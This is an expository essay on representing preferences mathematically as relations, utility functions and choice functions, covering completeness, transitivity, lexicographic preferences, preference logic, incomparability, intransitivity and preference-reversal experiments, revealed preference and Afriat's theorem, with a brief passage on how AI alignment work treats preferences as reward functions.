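# Preferences as Relations and as Utility or Reward Functions

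## Two ways to write down a preference

A preference is a comparison from somebody's point of view. Someone who prefers tea to coffee may like both drinks or neither. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers all build theories on preferences, and they have to put preferences into mathematical form before they can prove or compute anything. Most use either a preference relation or a utility function. A preference relation lists which options are at least as good as which others. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options.

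Economists used to treat utility numbers as basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they took utility to be a quantity of pleasure, and "she prefers X to Y" meant only that X gave her more of it. Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticized this view. Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should use comparisons of better and worse instead. The comparison then became the basic notion, and the utility function became a convenient summary of many comparisons. Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023) traces the formal idea of a preference relation to Ragnar Frisch in 1926.

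Writers now switch freely between the two forms, often within a paragraph. This is usually harmless, but it sometimes loses information or adds information that wasn't there. Some preferences can't be represented by any utility function.

### Mara's evening

Mara has a free evening and three ways to spend it. She can study (S), go to dinner with friends (D) or go to a concert (C). She ranks studying above dinner, and dinner above the concert. Written as a relation, her preference is a set of ordered pairs, where the pair (x, y) means that x is at least as good as y for her:

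(S, D), (S, C), (D, C), (S, S), (D, D), (C, C)

The relation includes pairs that match an option with itself because every option is at least as good as itself, and including these pairs makes the definitions simpler. The same preference can be written as a utility function, with one number each for S, D and C in that order. Both (2, 1, 0) and (100, 1, 0) represent it. Read as rankings, these two functions carry the same information, even though the second seems to show a much stronger preference for S.

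The relation and the function have different type signatures, meaning they differ in the kinds of objects they take as input and return as output. A third type, the choice function, is also relevant because it fits the evidence that an observer of Mara would collect.

| Formalism | What goes in | What comes out | Mara's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference relation | a pair of options | yes or no | (S, D) gives yes, (D, S) gives no |
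| Utility function | one option | a number | S gives 2 |
| Choice function | a menu of options | the chosen part of the menu | {D, C} gives {D} |

Lecture slides from Columbia University define the choice function (under the name "choice correspondence") as a rule that assigns each non-empty menu a non-empty subset of that menu. The subset may have more than one member because a person may be happy to take either of two things.

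The same set of answers can be written down as different types of mathematical object, and the choice is partly up to the writer. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a questionnaire that presents every pair of options and offers three replies: I prefer x to y, I prefer y to x, or I regard them as equally desirable. They note that the replies could be coded as 1, −1 and 0, which would make the preference a function from pairs to three symbols. They instead follow the custom in economics and use the single relation "at least as good as", usually written x ≽ y. "I prefer x to y" then means that x ≽ y holds but y ≽ x does not, and "equally desirable" means that both hold.

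That coding has a fourth state, neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x, which the questionnaire does not offer. It is the natural way to record that a person has no view or cannot compare the two. *A Brief Tutorial on Preferences in AI* treats this state, incomparability, as distinct from strict preference and indifference.

However, a relation of this kind cannot represent how strongly someone feels about the options. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that people also say things like "I like a much better than b" or "I love a and hate b", but their model keeps only the ranking.

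### Complete, transitive, or neither

Two properties decide whether a relation behaves like a list of numbers.

A relation is complete if, for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A preorder is a transitive relation that ranks every option as at least as good as itself. It may leave some pairs unranked, but if it ranks every pair it is a complete preorder, which is what economists usually mean by "preference relation." Mara's six pairs form a complete preorder.

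Completeness is a strong requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone choosing among five objects who knows that she likes A best. She does not need to rank the other four and may never do so, though she might be able to if she thought about it. Other gaps in a person's preferences seem harder to fill. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct.

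Transitivity seems harder to give up, and a well-known argument for it is the money pump. Take a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now holds the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and nothing in her preferences stops the dealer from starting again. The argument works only if she keeps paying for each swap no matter what she has already spent, and a real collector might well refuse.

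An example on the other side is a row of a thousand cups of coffee. The first has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, and she plainly isn't. The intransitivity comes more from the limits of her senses than from muddled thinking, so it is hard to dismiss as a mistake she ought to correct.

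People's answers often violate transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with nine holiday packages that differed in city, hotel, food and price, making 36 pairs. By April 2018 about 1,300 people had responded, and only 15% of them had answered without a single violation. The median participant was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of participants violated transitivity on one set in which two of the three packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. Osborne and Rubinstein call the questionnaire long and exhausting, and they remark that people tend to be embarrassed by their intransitivities and to revise them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about unrevised answers but weaker evidence about what the same people would prefer after a second look.

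### From numbers to comparisons and back

A utility function u is easy to convert into a relation: x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). This relation is complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and it is transitive because ≥ is transitive for numbers. So anyone who writes a person's preferences as a utility function assumes both properties, whether or not the preferences satisfy them. No utility function can represent the preferences of a collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, or of someone who can't compare pandas with pyramids.

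A complete and transitive relation over a finite number of options can also be turned into a utility function. One such function sets u(x) to the number of options that x is at least as good as, counting x itself. For Mara, studying is at least as good as all three options, dinner is at least as good as two, and the concert is at least as good as only itself, so the utilities are (3, 2, 1).

To see that counting always works, take any two options x and y.

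- Suppose x ≽ y. By transitivity, x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. So x's count includes everything in y's count, and u(x) ≥ u(y).
- Suppose instead that x ≽ y fails. By completeness y ≽ x, so y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count does not. Hence u(y) > u(x).

Together, the two cases show that x ≽ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Economists call a function with this property a utility function that represents the relation. A representation theorem establishes that any relation meeting certain conditions has such a representation, and this is about the simplest one. Osborne and Rubinstein prove it differently, by assigning 1 to the worst options, removing them, assigning 2 to the worst of those that remain, and so on. The two methods can produce different numbers when there are ties, but both represent the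 relation. If a is best, b and c are tied next, and d is worst, counting gives 4, 3, 3, 1 and removing the worst options gives 3, 2, 2, 1.

The proof needs both conditions. Suppose Mara ranks studying above the other two options but has never compared dinner with the concert. Counting still assigns 3 to studying and 1 each to dinner and the concert. The equal numbers suggest that she is indifferent between dinner and the concert, when she actually has no view. Weaker methods can handle such gaps. One gives the better option the higher number whenever one option is better, but doesn't infer preferences from the numbers. Another uses a family of utility functions and counts x as at least as good as y only when every function in the family agrees. With either method, a single list of numbers is no longer enough to determine every comparison. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference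 theory*, traces the second method through several economists, including himself.

### A preference that no numbers fit

With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity are not enough to guarantee that a utility function can represent a preference. The standard counterexample is a lexicographic preference, named after the way dictionaries order words. One feature decides, and a second matters only for breaking ties. For example, a person might always choose the safer car and compare prices only when two cars are equally safe.

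On a finite set, a utility function can represent such preferences. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The function 50 × row − column + 1 represents her preference and numbers the seats from 1 to 2,000. Multiplying the row by 50 makes a difference of one row count for more than any move along a row.

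We can replace the seats with all the points of a square whose coordinates both run from 0 to 1. The first coordinate has priority and the second breaks ties, so (0.3, 0.1) beats (0.2, 0.9), which beats (0.2, 0.8). No multiplier works here, because any step in the first coordinate, however small, has to outweigh the whole length of the second. This rules out only one kind of formula. Osborne and Rubinstein credit Gérard Debreu in 1954 with the following proof that no function of any kind works.

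Suppose some function u did represent the preference. For each number r between 0 and 1, the point (r, 1) is strictly better than (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0). The gap between these two values contains a fraction, as every gap between real numbers does, so we can pick one for each r. If a is greater than b, then (a, 0) is better than (b, 1), so the whole gap for a lies above the whole gap for b, and the two fractions must differ. Every real number between 0 and 1 would then have its own fraction. But Georg Cantor showed that there are too few fractions for this, because they can be listed one after another and no list contains all the real numbers in that interval. So u cannot exist.

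A complete and transitive relation has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of options (one whose members can be listed) such that, whenever x is strictly better than y, some z in the set satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. This is Debreu's condition, which Mandler also credits to Garrett Birkhoff (1948). The square fails it because each vertical line needs its own z and there are too many lines to list. Courses often teach the special case of continuous preferences, but notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that continuity isn't necessary, since some discontinuous preferences have discontinuous utility functions.

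This obstacle matters little in practice, because no computer will ever be given every point in a square. It is interesting because the preference has no missing comparisons and no cycles, yet no function that assigns each point a single real number can represent it. Assigning each point a pair of numbers does work, if pairs are compared by their first numbers and ties are broken by their second.

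### How little an ordinal utility contains

When a utility function exists, it is never the only one. If u represents a preference, so does f(u) for any increasing function f, meaning one that turns larger numbers into larger numbers. This is because u(x) ≥ u(y) holds exactly when f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)). Mara's two functions are an example, since the f that sends 0 to 0, 1 to 1 and 2 to 100 turns (2, 1, 0) into (100, 1, 0).

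The converse also holds. If u and w both represent the same relation, they tie on the same pairs of options and put every other pair in the same order, so the rule that sends each value of u to the matching value of w is well defined and increasing. Ordinal utility is therefore called unique up to increasing transformations. Because these transformations preserve only the order of the values, only the order is meaningful. With (2, 1, 0), Mara's step from concert to dinner is as big as her step from dinner to studying, while with (100, 1, 0) it is 99 times as big. Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so the relative size of the steps is not part of her preferences.

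In a cardinal utility function, the differences between values are meaningful, just as a two-degree rise in temperature is the same size at 27°C as at 41°C. To construct one, a theorist needs more information than a ranking of S, D and C provides, and the classic source is a person's preferences over gambles.

An ordinal utility function on three options can express only 13 different preference relations, whatever numbers it assigns. Three options form nine ordered pairs, each of which is either in the relation or out of it, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. Of these, 29 are preorders, and only 13 of the preorders are complete: six strict rankings, six rankings with a single tie (three possible pairs, tied at the top or at the bottom), and one in which all the options tie. The other 16 preorders each leave at least one pair of options unranked, so no utility function matches any of them.

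The same 13 rankings appear in the other formats. The three-question version of the questionnaire has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible answer sheets, and 14 of them break transitivity, leaving the 13. There are 189 possible choice functions on three options, since each of the three two-item menus allows three outputs and the full menu allows seven. Only 13 of them describe someone who always picks the top of one fixed ranking.

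### Four things the word can mean

So far we have not specified where "Mara prefers studying" comes from. It could come from something she says, a spoken or unspoken judgement, a pattern in what she does on free evenings, or what she would conclude with better information and clearer thinking. These can easily differ. For example, Mara may tell her parents that studying comes first, never have privately compared dinner with the concert, and spend most free evenings at dinner.

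Dan Hendrycks's textbook, *The AI Safety Book*, distinguishes three of the four. Stated preferences are those people express, revealed preferences are those an observer infers from their choices, and idealised preferences are those they would hold with perfect information and judgement. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws a similar line between AI systems that follow the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and systems that follow informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if rational and informed. Osborne and Rubinstein adopt the remaining one, the mental judgement. For them a preference describes an attitude outside the context of any choice, so a person can have preferences about the weather, or about what she would have done had she lived 3,000 years ago.

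Statements and mental judgements are usually written as relations. That is how the questionnaire works, and a sentence like "I'd rather study than go out" already compares two options. Patterns of choice and idealised verdicts are usually written as functions. Gabriel describes alignment with revealed preferences as constructing a utility curve for a person or group from observation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classes inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a numerical reward from behaviour, under revealed preferences. It treats versions that try to correct for human biases as attempts to recover informed preferences, again as a reward function.

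So far there is little reason to think this pairing is more than a habit. People state numbers as readily as comparisons, as when they give a film four stars. Choices are first recorded as a choice function, which an analyst has to do some work to turn into a utility function. Gabriel describes his utility curve as a function that ranks alternatives, and a ranking is what a relation records. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also gives a reason to doubt the pairing. It argues that a reward function could, with minor modifications, encode any of the targets on Gabriel's list, including instructions and expressed intentions.

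Six ordered pairs and the utilities (2, 1, 0) both capture Mara's ranking of S over D over C, whether that ranking is her announcement, her private opinion, her habit or her considered verdict. The choice of form matters if she has never compared dinner with the concert, because then no utility function fits. It also matters if somebody wants the gap between 100 and 1 to mean something, because her ranking of the three evenings doesn't give the sizes of the gaps between them.

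## Stated preferences and mental judgements as relations

When Mara tells her parents that she prefers studying to dinner, the natural reading is that she is reporting a judgement. On this view, it makes sense to write stated preferences as relations because the judgement is itself a comparison. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that words like "good" and "desired" evaluate one item at a time.

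### Judgements that take everything into account

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2012) defends a detailed version of this view in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, where he distinguishes four uses of "prefer". A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys the beef more. A university that gives preference to some applicants gives them a better chance of admission. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad only wants to know which she will choose. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it to be better, a judgement Hausman calls a comparative evaluation.

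A comparative evaluation is partial if it concerns one criterion and total if it covers everything the person considers relevant. Hausman's example is Margaret Thatcher, who might have objected to state health care on ideological grounds while favouring a stronger National Health Service on political ones. She would have had to settle that conflict to reach a total evaluation.

Hausman argues that preferences in economics are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. Economists explain choices by a person's preferences, her beliefs and the constraints she faces. If a moral commitment could change her choice without changing any of these, the explanation would fail, so her preferences must already reflect the commitment. Preferring something is therefore different from thinking it better for oneself. A voter can prefer that one party win the Senate while rightly believing that the result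 won't affect her.

Total evaluations are very demanding. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on how much he has eaten, whether he is on a diet and whether the second scoop might drip on his suit. For his ranking to stay the same across contexts, he has to rank complete states of the world rather than scoops, and nobody has ranked all of those states. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, accepts this and treats completeness and transitivity as idealisations, so a person whose preferences have gaps still has preferences.

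That paper is partly a reply to Angner's *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), which argues that economists neither use Hausman's concept nor need any explicit definition of preference. Hausman answers that "total" is the opposite of "partial", so a total evaluation can still be careless, resting on a whim and collapsing on reflection. This deals with the worry that his definition requires people to deliberate carefully before they can have a preference. It doesn't show that economists need the definition, and if Angner is right, the formal conditions on a preference relation may be all that economists need to know about preferences. The argument belongs to a wider dispute between mentalists, who think preferences are states of mind, and behaviourists, who think they are patterns of choice.

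### Dogs, cats and other things being equal

People seldom state preferences between complete states of the world. They say, for example, that they would rather have a dog than a cat, although they could have both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this could mean that having a dog and no cat is better than having a cat and no dog. If the speaker already has a cat, it could mean that having both animals is better than having only the cat.

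Preference logic is the study of the logical relations between such sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces it to Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963). Von Wright built his logic on five principles. Two are the familiar principles that if p is better than q then q is not better than p, and that "better than" is transitive. The other three specify what it means to prefer one kind of thing to another.

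- Expansion: p is better than q exactly when p without q is better than q without p. This selects the first reading of the sentence about dogs.
- Distribution: someone who prefers flying to taking a bus or a train prefers flying to the bus and also prefers flying to the train.
- Amplification: p is better than q exactly when p with r is better than q with r, and p without r is better than q without r, for any unrelated r.

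Amplification is the "other things equal" (*ceteris paribus*) clause. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) illustrates it with someone who prefers her raincoat to her umbrella. She may still prefer the umbrella with boots to the raincoat without boots. Amplification removes the apparent conflict, because her original preference only compares cases where she has boots in both or in neither. Expansion is more controversial. The paper mentions an extended criticism by Jennings, who concluded that expansion is a principle about choice rather than preference.

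Von Wright gave rules for manipulating sentences but did not say precisely which facts make them true. Later logicians started from a ranking of complete situations and asked when a sentence about kinds of situation follows from it. They call this step lifting. Suppose Mara's evenings also differ in how she gets home, and she ranks them like this, from best to worst:

dinner and a taxi, concert and a taxi, dinner and the night bus, concert and the night bus

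Whether she prefers dinner to concerts depends on how we lift the ranking.

| What "prefers A to B" means | Dinner to concert | Concert to dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Every A evening is better than every B evening | no | no |
| For every B evening, some A evening is better | yes | no |
| Some A evening is better than some B evening | yes | yes |
| A is better than B whenever the journey home is the same | yes | no |

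The reading in the third row can't be a strict preference, since it holds in both directions. The reading in the first row is so demanding that a single taxi ride makes it false. Van Benthem and colleagues define eight such readings and argue that von Wright's, shown in the last row, is the first-row reading applied separately within each group of situations that are alike in other respects.

A person can rank every situation and still be unable to state a preference of this kind. Suppose the restaurant is a long walk from the night bus, so Mara prefers dinner when she has a taxi and the concert when she doesn't. She can still rank all four evenings, but other things being equal, she prefers neither dinner to concerts nor concerts to dinner. Von Wright (1972) made the general point in *The logic of preference reconsidered* that such preferences are asymmetric and transitive but do not form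 a linear order. He blamed much of the confusion in the subject on people failing to notice this. So if someone states no preference between two kinds of thing, that is weak evidence that she leaves particular cases unranked.

Computer scientists record the missing condition with a conditional preference network, or CP-net, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features whose ranking depends on it, plus a small table for each feature. Mara's table for the activity has one line ranking dinner over concert if there is a taxi, and another ranking concert over dinner if there is not. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible outcomes, but 20 lines are enough to state all the conditional preferences if each feature depends on at most one other.

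"Other things equal" also differs from "in normal conditions", though people use the same phrase for both. In the encyclopedia's example, a man prefers red wine to white, but not when only the red is poisoned. Both readings allow this exception. If both glasses are poisoned, however, the strict "equal" reading still implies that he prefers the red, while the "normal" reading doesn't imply a preference either way.

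### The concert with free drinks

Some gaps remain even when the options are fully described. Suppose Mara has thought hard about dinner (D) and the concert (C) but can't rank them. The venue then offers free drinks. She prefers the concert with drinks (C+) to C, but she still can't rank C+ against D.

If Mara's preferences are transitive, the small-improvement argument shows that she was not indifferent between C and D. Indifference would imply C ≽ D. She strictly prefers C+ to C, so C+ ≽ C, and transitivity would give C+ ≽ D. D ≽ C+ could not also hold, because together with C ≽ D it would give C ≽ C+, contradicting her strict preference for C+ over C. She would therefore strictly prefer C+ to D, but she does not.

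Joseph Raz used this pattern in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) as the mark of incommensurable options. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), agreed that neither option is better and that they are not equally good, but denied that they must therefore be incomparable. She proposed a fourth relation, being "on a par". Mara's relation contains neither (C, D) nor (D, C) on either view, so an ordinary preference relation can't distinguish parity from incomparability.

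Halldén had already distinguished two meanings of "equally good". In the negative sense, two things are equally good when neither is better than the other. In the positive sense, they are equally good when everything better than one is better than the other, and everything worse than one is worse than the other. Dinner and the concert are equally good only in the negative sense, because C+ is better than the concert but not better than dinner. Slightly improving one option and comparing it with the other is a practical way to test for the positive sense.

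One reply is that Mara has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap: those that more reflection or information would close in exactly one way, those that could close in several ways, and those that nothing would close. According to this reply, Mara's gap is the first kind. That is plausible if the question is which evening would turn out better, since she may know little about the band. It is less plausible if a preference is a judgement, because she can't discover a judgement she hasn't made. Chang's examples include tastes in hot drinks, where it is hard to name a fact that the drinker is missing.

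John Broome replies in his 1997 essay *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* that "better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Five complete rankings of C, C+ and D put C+ above C: dinner can come top, middle or bottom, or tie with either concert. If Mara's preferences are vague, none of the five is definitely hers. All five agree only that C+ is better than C, which is also the only comparison between different options in the relation of someone who finds dinner incomparable with either concert. Both sides can therefore write down the same set of pairs while disagreeing about what a missing pair means.

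The argument also relies on transitivity, and the example of the thousand cups of coffee gives us reason to doubt that indifference is transitive. Perhaps Mara can judge how good an evening is only within a wide margin of error. We could give each option an interval instead of a number, and call one option better only when its whole interval lies above the other's. With 4 to 5 for the concert, 6 to 7 for the concert with drinks and 1 to 10 for dinner, this rule gives her three answers.

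This stops working if dinner can also improve. Let D+ be dinner with a free dessert, which Mara prefers to D, and suppose she can't rank either dinner against either concert. The interval for C+ must lie wholly above that for C, and the interval for D+ wholly above that for D. If the top of C's interval is at least as high as the top of D's, then C+ also lies wholly above D. If it is lower, then D+ lies wholly above C. Either way, the intervals add a comparison that Mara hasn't made, whereas a relation can omit it.

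### Tversky's gambles

A relation can also record judgements that conflict. The best-known evidence that people make such judgements comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky used five gambles, each shown as a wheel with a shaded sector for the chance of winning and the prize written above it.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
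| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring sectors look almost the same, so Tversky expected people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in probability between a and e is obvious, so he expected them to choose e over a, completing a cycle. People who choose this way decide by probability when the difference is large enough to notice, and otherwise by prize, a rule similar to a lexicographic preference. The rule gives a choice for every pair, so the resulting relation is complete, but no utility function represents it because it contains a cycle.

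Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed some tendency towards the pattern. Each then faced every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six produced the cycle he had predicted. Because he had selected them for this tendency, the experiment can show that some people behave this way but not how common they are.

Even that conclusion depends on how we treat inconsistent answers. Participants didn't choose the same gamble all 20 times, so Tversky counted x as preferred to y when a participant chose x over y at least half the time, and asked whether these majority preferences were transitive. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more suitable test and found only one participant's violation statistically significant.

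Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober made a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person whose ranking changes from day to day can make majority choices that form a cycle without ever holding a cyclic preference. Suppose that on any evening Mara is equally likely to have one of three transitive rankings: S over D over C, D over C over S, or C over S over D. She then chooses S over D two-thirds of the time, and likewise D over C and C over S.

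This explanation can be tested. A strict transitive ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences S over D, D over C and C over S. So if Mara always has some such ranking, the three choice frequencies can add up to at most 2, which is their total in the example. A higher total, beyond what chance would explain, would be evidence of real cycles. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied a model of this kind to Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with changing but transitive preferences. This seriously weakens the evidence for stable cycles, but explaining the choices this way means giving up the idea that one fixed relation describes the person.

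### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can say what each option is worth to them as well as which they prefer. In experiments on preference reversal, people often choose one of two bets but say the other is worth more to them. If judgements lie behind people's answers, the two questions should put the bets in the same order.

The usual design pairs a safe bet with a long shot. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. In a study reported in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 students to choose within six pairs of this kind and later to price each bet separately. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen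 the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979) openly set out to discredit this work as it applied to economics in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They listed 13 possible explanations, including that the experimenters were psychologists and participants might suspect them of trickery. To check whether participants were just being careless, Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee and another according to its answers.

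For the second group, they used a procedure from Becker, DeGroot and Marschak that is meant to give participants an incentive to answer honestly. The participant names the lowest price at which she would sell a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. Otherwise, she plays the bet. Her price affects whether she sells but not how much she receives if she does, so naming too high a price can only make her miss a sale she wanted, and naming too low a price can only force her into one she didn't.

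Real money did not remove the effect. When participants chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group with incentives. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only about one time in ten. If people had been making careless mistakes, one would expect the two kinds of reversal to occur at more similar rates.

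Grether and Plott wrote that the inconsistency went deeper than a failure of transitivity. Someone might choose the safe bet over the long shot but price the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. If she finds each bet exactly as good as its price, her preferences form a cycle: she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as $5, prefers $5 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the safe bet. But she may not find the long shot exactly as good as $5. Her choices could then be transitive, and only the price would be inconsistent with them.

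Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices, such as $4.50 in the example. Someone with cyclic preferences would take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safe bet. Someone who had overpriced the long shot would take the cash over the long shot, despite having just priced it at $5. About a tenth of the reversals they analysed were cycles, and about two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. A likely reason is that people who have to answer in dollars start from the $16 prize and don't adjust far enough for the small chance of winning it.

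Random variation probably contributes as well. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by the form of the answer combined with people's tendency not to always choose the same way twice. They also note that Cox and Grether (1996) made reversals less frequent using repeated markets. Practice therefore seems to help, although it isn't obvious whether participants were discovering what they had preferred all along or learning how to set a price.

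### When the question shapes the answer

Some psychologists conclude that people often have no settled preference to report. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Payne, Bettman and Johnson, people construct total preferences when asked for them, and the context and wording affect the result. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a similar account of deliberation in 1981, in which people assign weights to their reasons as part of deciding, rather than beforehand.

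If this is right, a preference relation should take a question as an input, along with a pair of options. The person in the example then has two relations, one for each question. She ranks the safe bet higher when asked "Which would you choose?" and the long shot higher when asked "What is each worth to you?" Each relation can be complete and transitive, and the second always will be if she prices every bet, because prices are numbers.

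If a researcher doesn't record which question each answer came from, the resulting relation shows preferences that nobody expressed. If the researcher pools the answers, the relation contains both (safe, long) and (long, safe), and the person looks indifferent. If the researcher keeps only the comparisons on which both questions agree, the pair disappears and the two bets look incomparable. The researcher can test for indifference by adding ten cents to the long shot's prize, because an indifferent person should then choose it. Someone who still chooses the safe bet, and still puts a higher price on the long shot, was not indifferent under either question.

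The experiments support the constructive view most strongly for choices between options of nearly equal value. Researchers designed the bets to be worth nearly the same on average, and few participants can have already had an opinion about an 11 in 36 chance of $16. The results don't justify inferring that Mara constructs her preference for a free evening over a broken leg when somebody asks about it.

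The wording and order of questions can also affect answers. People answering Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire, for example, treated two descriptions of the same Paris weekend differently. But adding inputs to capture such effects can make the relation less useful for prediction. If every change of wording counts as a new question, no two answers can conflict, and we can't use a person's past answers to predict her next one. To use the extended relation for prediction, a researcher has to decide which differences between questions to ignore.

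## Revealed preferences, where utility is read off choices

If people's answers change with the question, an observer could ignore the answers and watch what people do. Paul Samuelson proposed this to economists in 1938. He wanted to get rid of utility and start from choices, which anyone could observe. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists who set out to do without utility functions ended up with good tools for constructing them.

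### From choices to numbers

Suppose an observer watches Mara on evenings when only two of her three options are available. She picks the concert over studying, the concert over dinner, and dinner over studying. The observer records this as a choice function that maps {C, S} to {C}, {C, D} to {C}, and {D, S} to {D}.

The simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for turning a choice function into a relation counts x as at least as good as y if the person chose x from some menu that contained y. Mara's choices give the pairs (C, S), (C, D) and (D, S), plus each option paired with itself. This relation is complete and transitive, so a utility function represents it, for example 2 for the concert, 1 for dinner and 0 for studying. This is the reverse of Mara's original ranking, which put studying first, dinner second and the concert last.

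Now suppose that one evening all three options are open and she goes to dinner. No utility function fits all four choices. For dinner to be a best choice among the three, its number must be at least as high as the concert's. But she chose the concert over dinner when those were the only two options, so the concert's number must be higher.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out this kind of conflict. Someone may choose several options from a menu if she finds each acceptable. Under the axiom, if she chooses x from a menu that contains y, then whenever she chooses y from a menu that contains x, she also chooses x. If she always chooses just one option, then once she has chosen x over y, she never chooses y when x is available.

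The weak axiom is equivalent to two simpler conditions. The first is that an option chosen from a large menu must also be chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. Mara violates this because she chooses dinner when all three options are available, but not when the only options are dinner and the concert. The second is that if two options are tied as choices from a small menu, any larger menu must leave both acceptable or neither. If Mara finds two restaurants within walking distance equally acceptable, for example, she can't find only one of them acceptable once she has a car and more restaurants to choose from.

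If the observer has seen Mara's choices from every menu of two or three options, the weak axiom guarantees a complete and transitive relation that accounts for them. To see why, say that x ≽ y when she chooses x from {x, y}, perhaps along with y. She always chooses something, so the relation is complete. For transitivity, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider what she chooses from {x, y, z}.

- If she chooses z, then by the weak axiom she also chooses y, because she chose y from {y, z}.
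- If she chooses y, then by the weak axiom she also chooses x, because she chose x from {x, y}.

So x is among her choices in every case. If she chooses z from the menu {x, z}, the weak axiom requires her to choose x as well, since she chose x from a menu containing z. If she doesn't choose z, she must choose x, the only other option. Either way, x ≽ z.

This result depends on observing choices from menus of three. Suppose the observer sees only pairs, and Mara picks studying over dinner, dinner over the concert and the concert over studying. Each pair of options appears on only one menu, so no two choices conflict and she satisfies the weak axiom. Yet her choices form a cycle, so no utility function fits them. If the observer also sees her choose from all three options, she will violate the axiom, because whichever one she picks, she has already turned it down for one of the others.

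Someone who picks exactly one option from each of Mara's three pairs and from her full menu could choose in 24 ways. The weak axiom rules out 18 of them, and the other six each match one strict ranking of the options.

But Mara's choices conflict only if the observer assumes that each pick was the only option she would have accepted, which watching her choose cannot show. A choice function lists every option she would have been willing to take, and the observer sees only the one she took. If she is indifferent between all three and tosses a coin, a utility function that gives them all the same number fits whatever she does, including the unexpected dinner.

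### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

A shopper usually chooses from everything her budget will buy, rather than from a menu of two or three options, and an economist sees one basket of goods for each set of prices. When the menus are budgets, the weak axiom may not rule out cycles of three or more baskets. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out these longer cycles too.

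Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem gives the condition under which a utility function that increases with the quantity of each good fits a finite record of prices and purchases. One basket is revealed at least as good as another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more, and revealed strictly better if the other cost less. Such a function exists if and only if no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict one leads back to its starting basket. When the record passes this test, Afriat's method constructs the function.

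Suppose dinners cost $10 and concerts $20 in March, and Mara buys two dinners and three concerts for $80. In April the prices swap, and she buys three dinners and two concerts, again for $80. At each month's prices, the other month's basket would have cost only $70, so each basket is revealed strictly better than the other, and no increasing utility function fits both choices.

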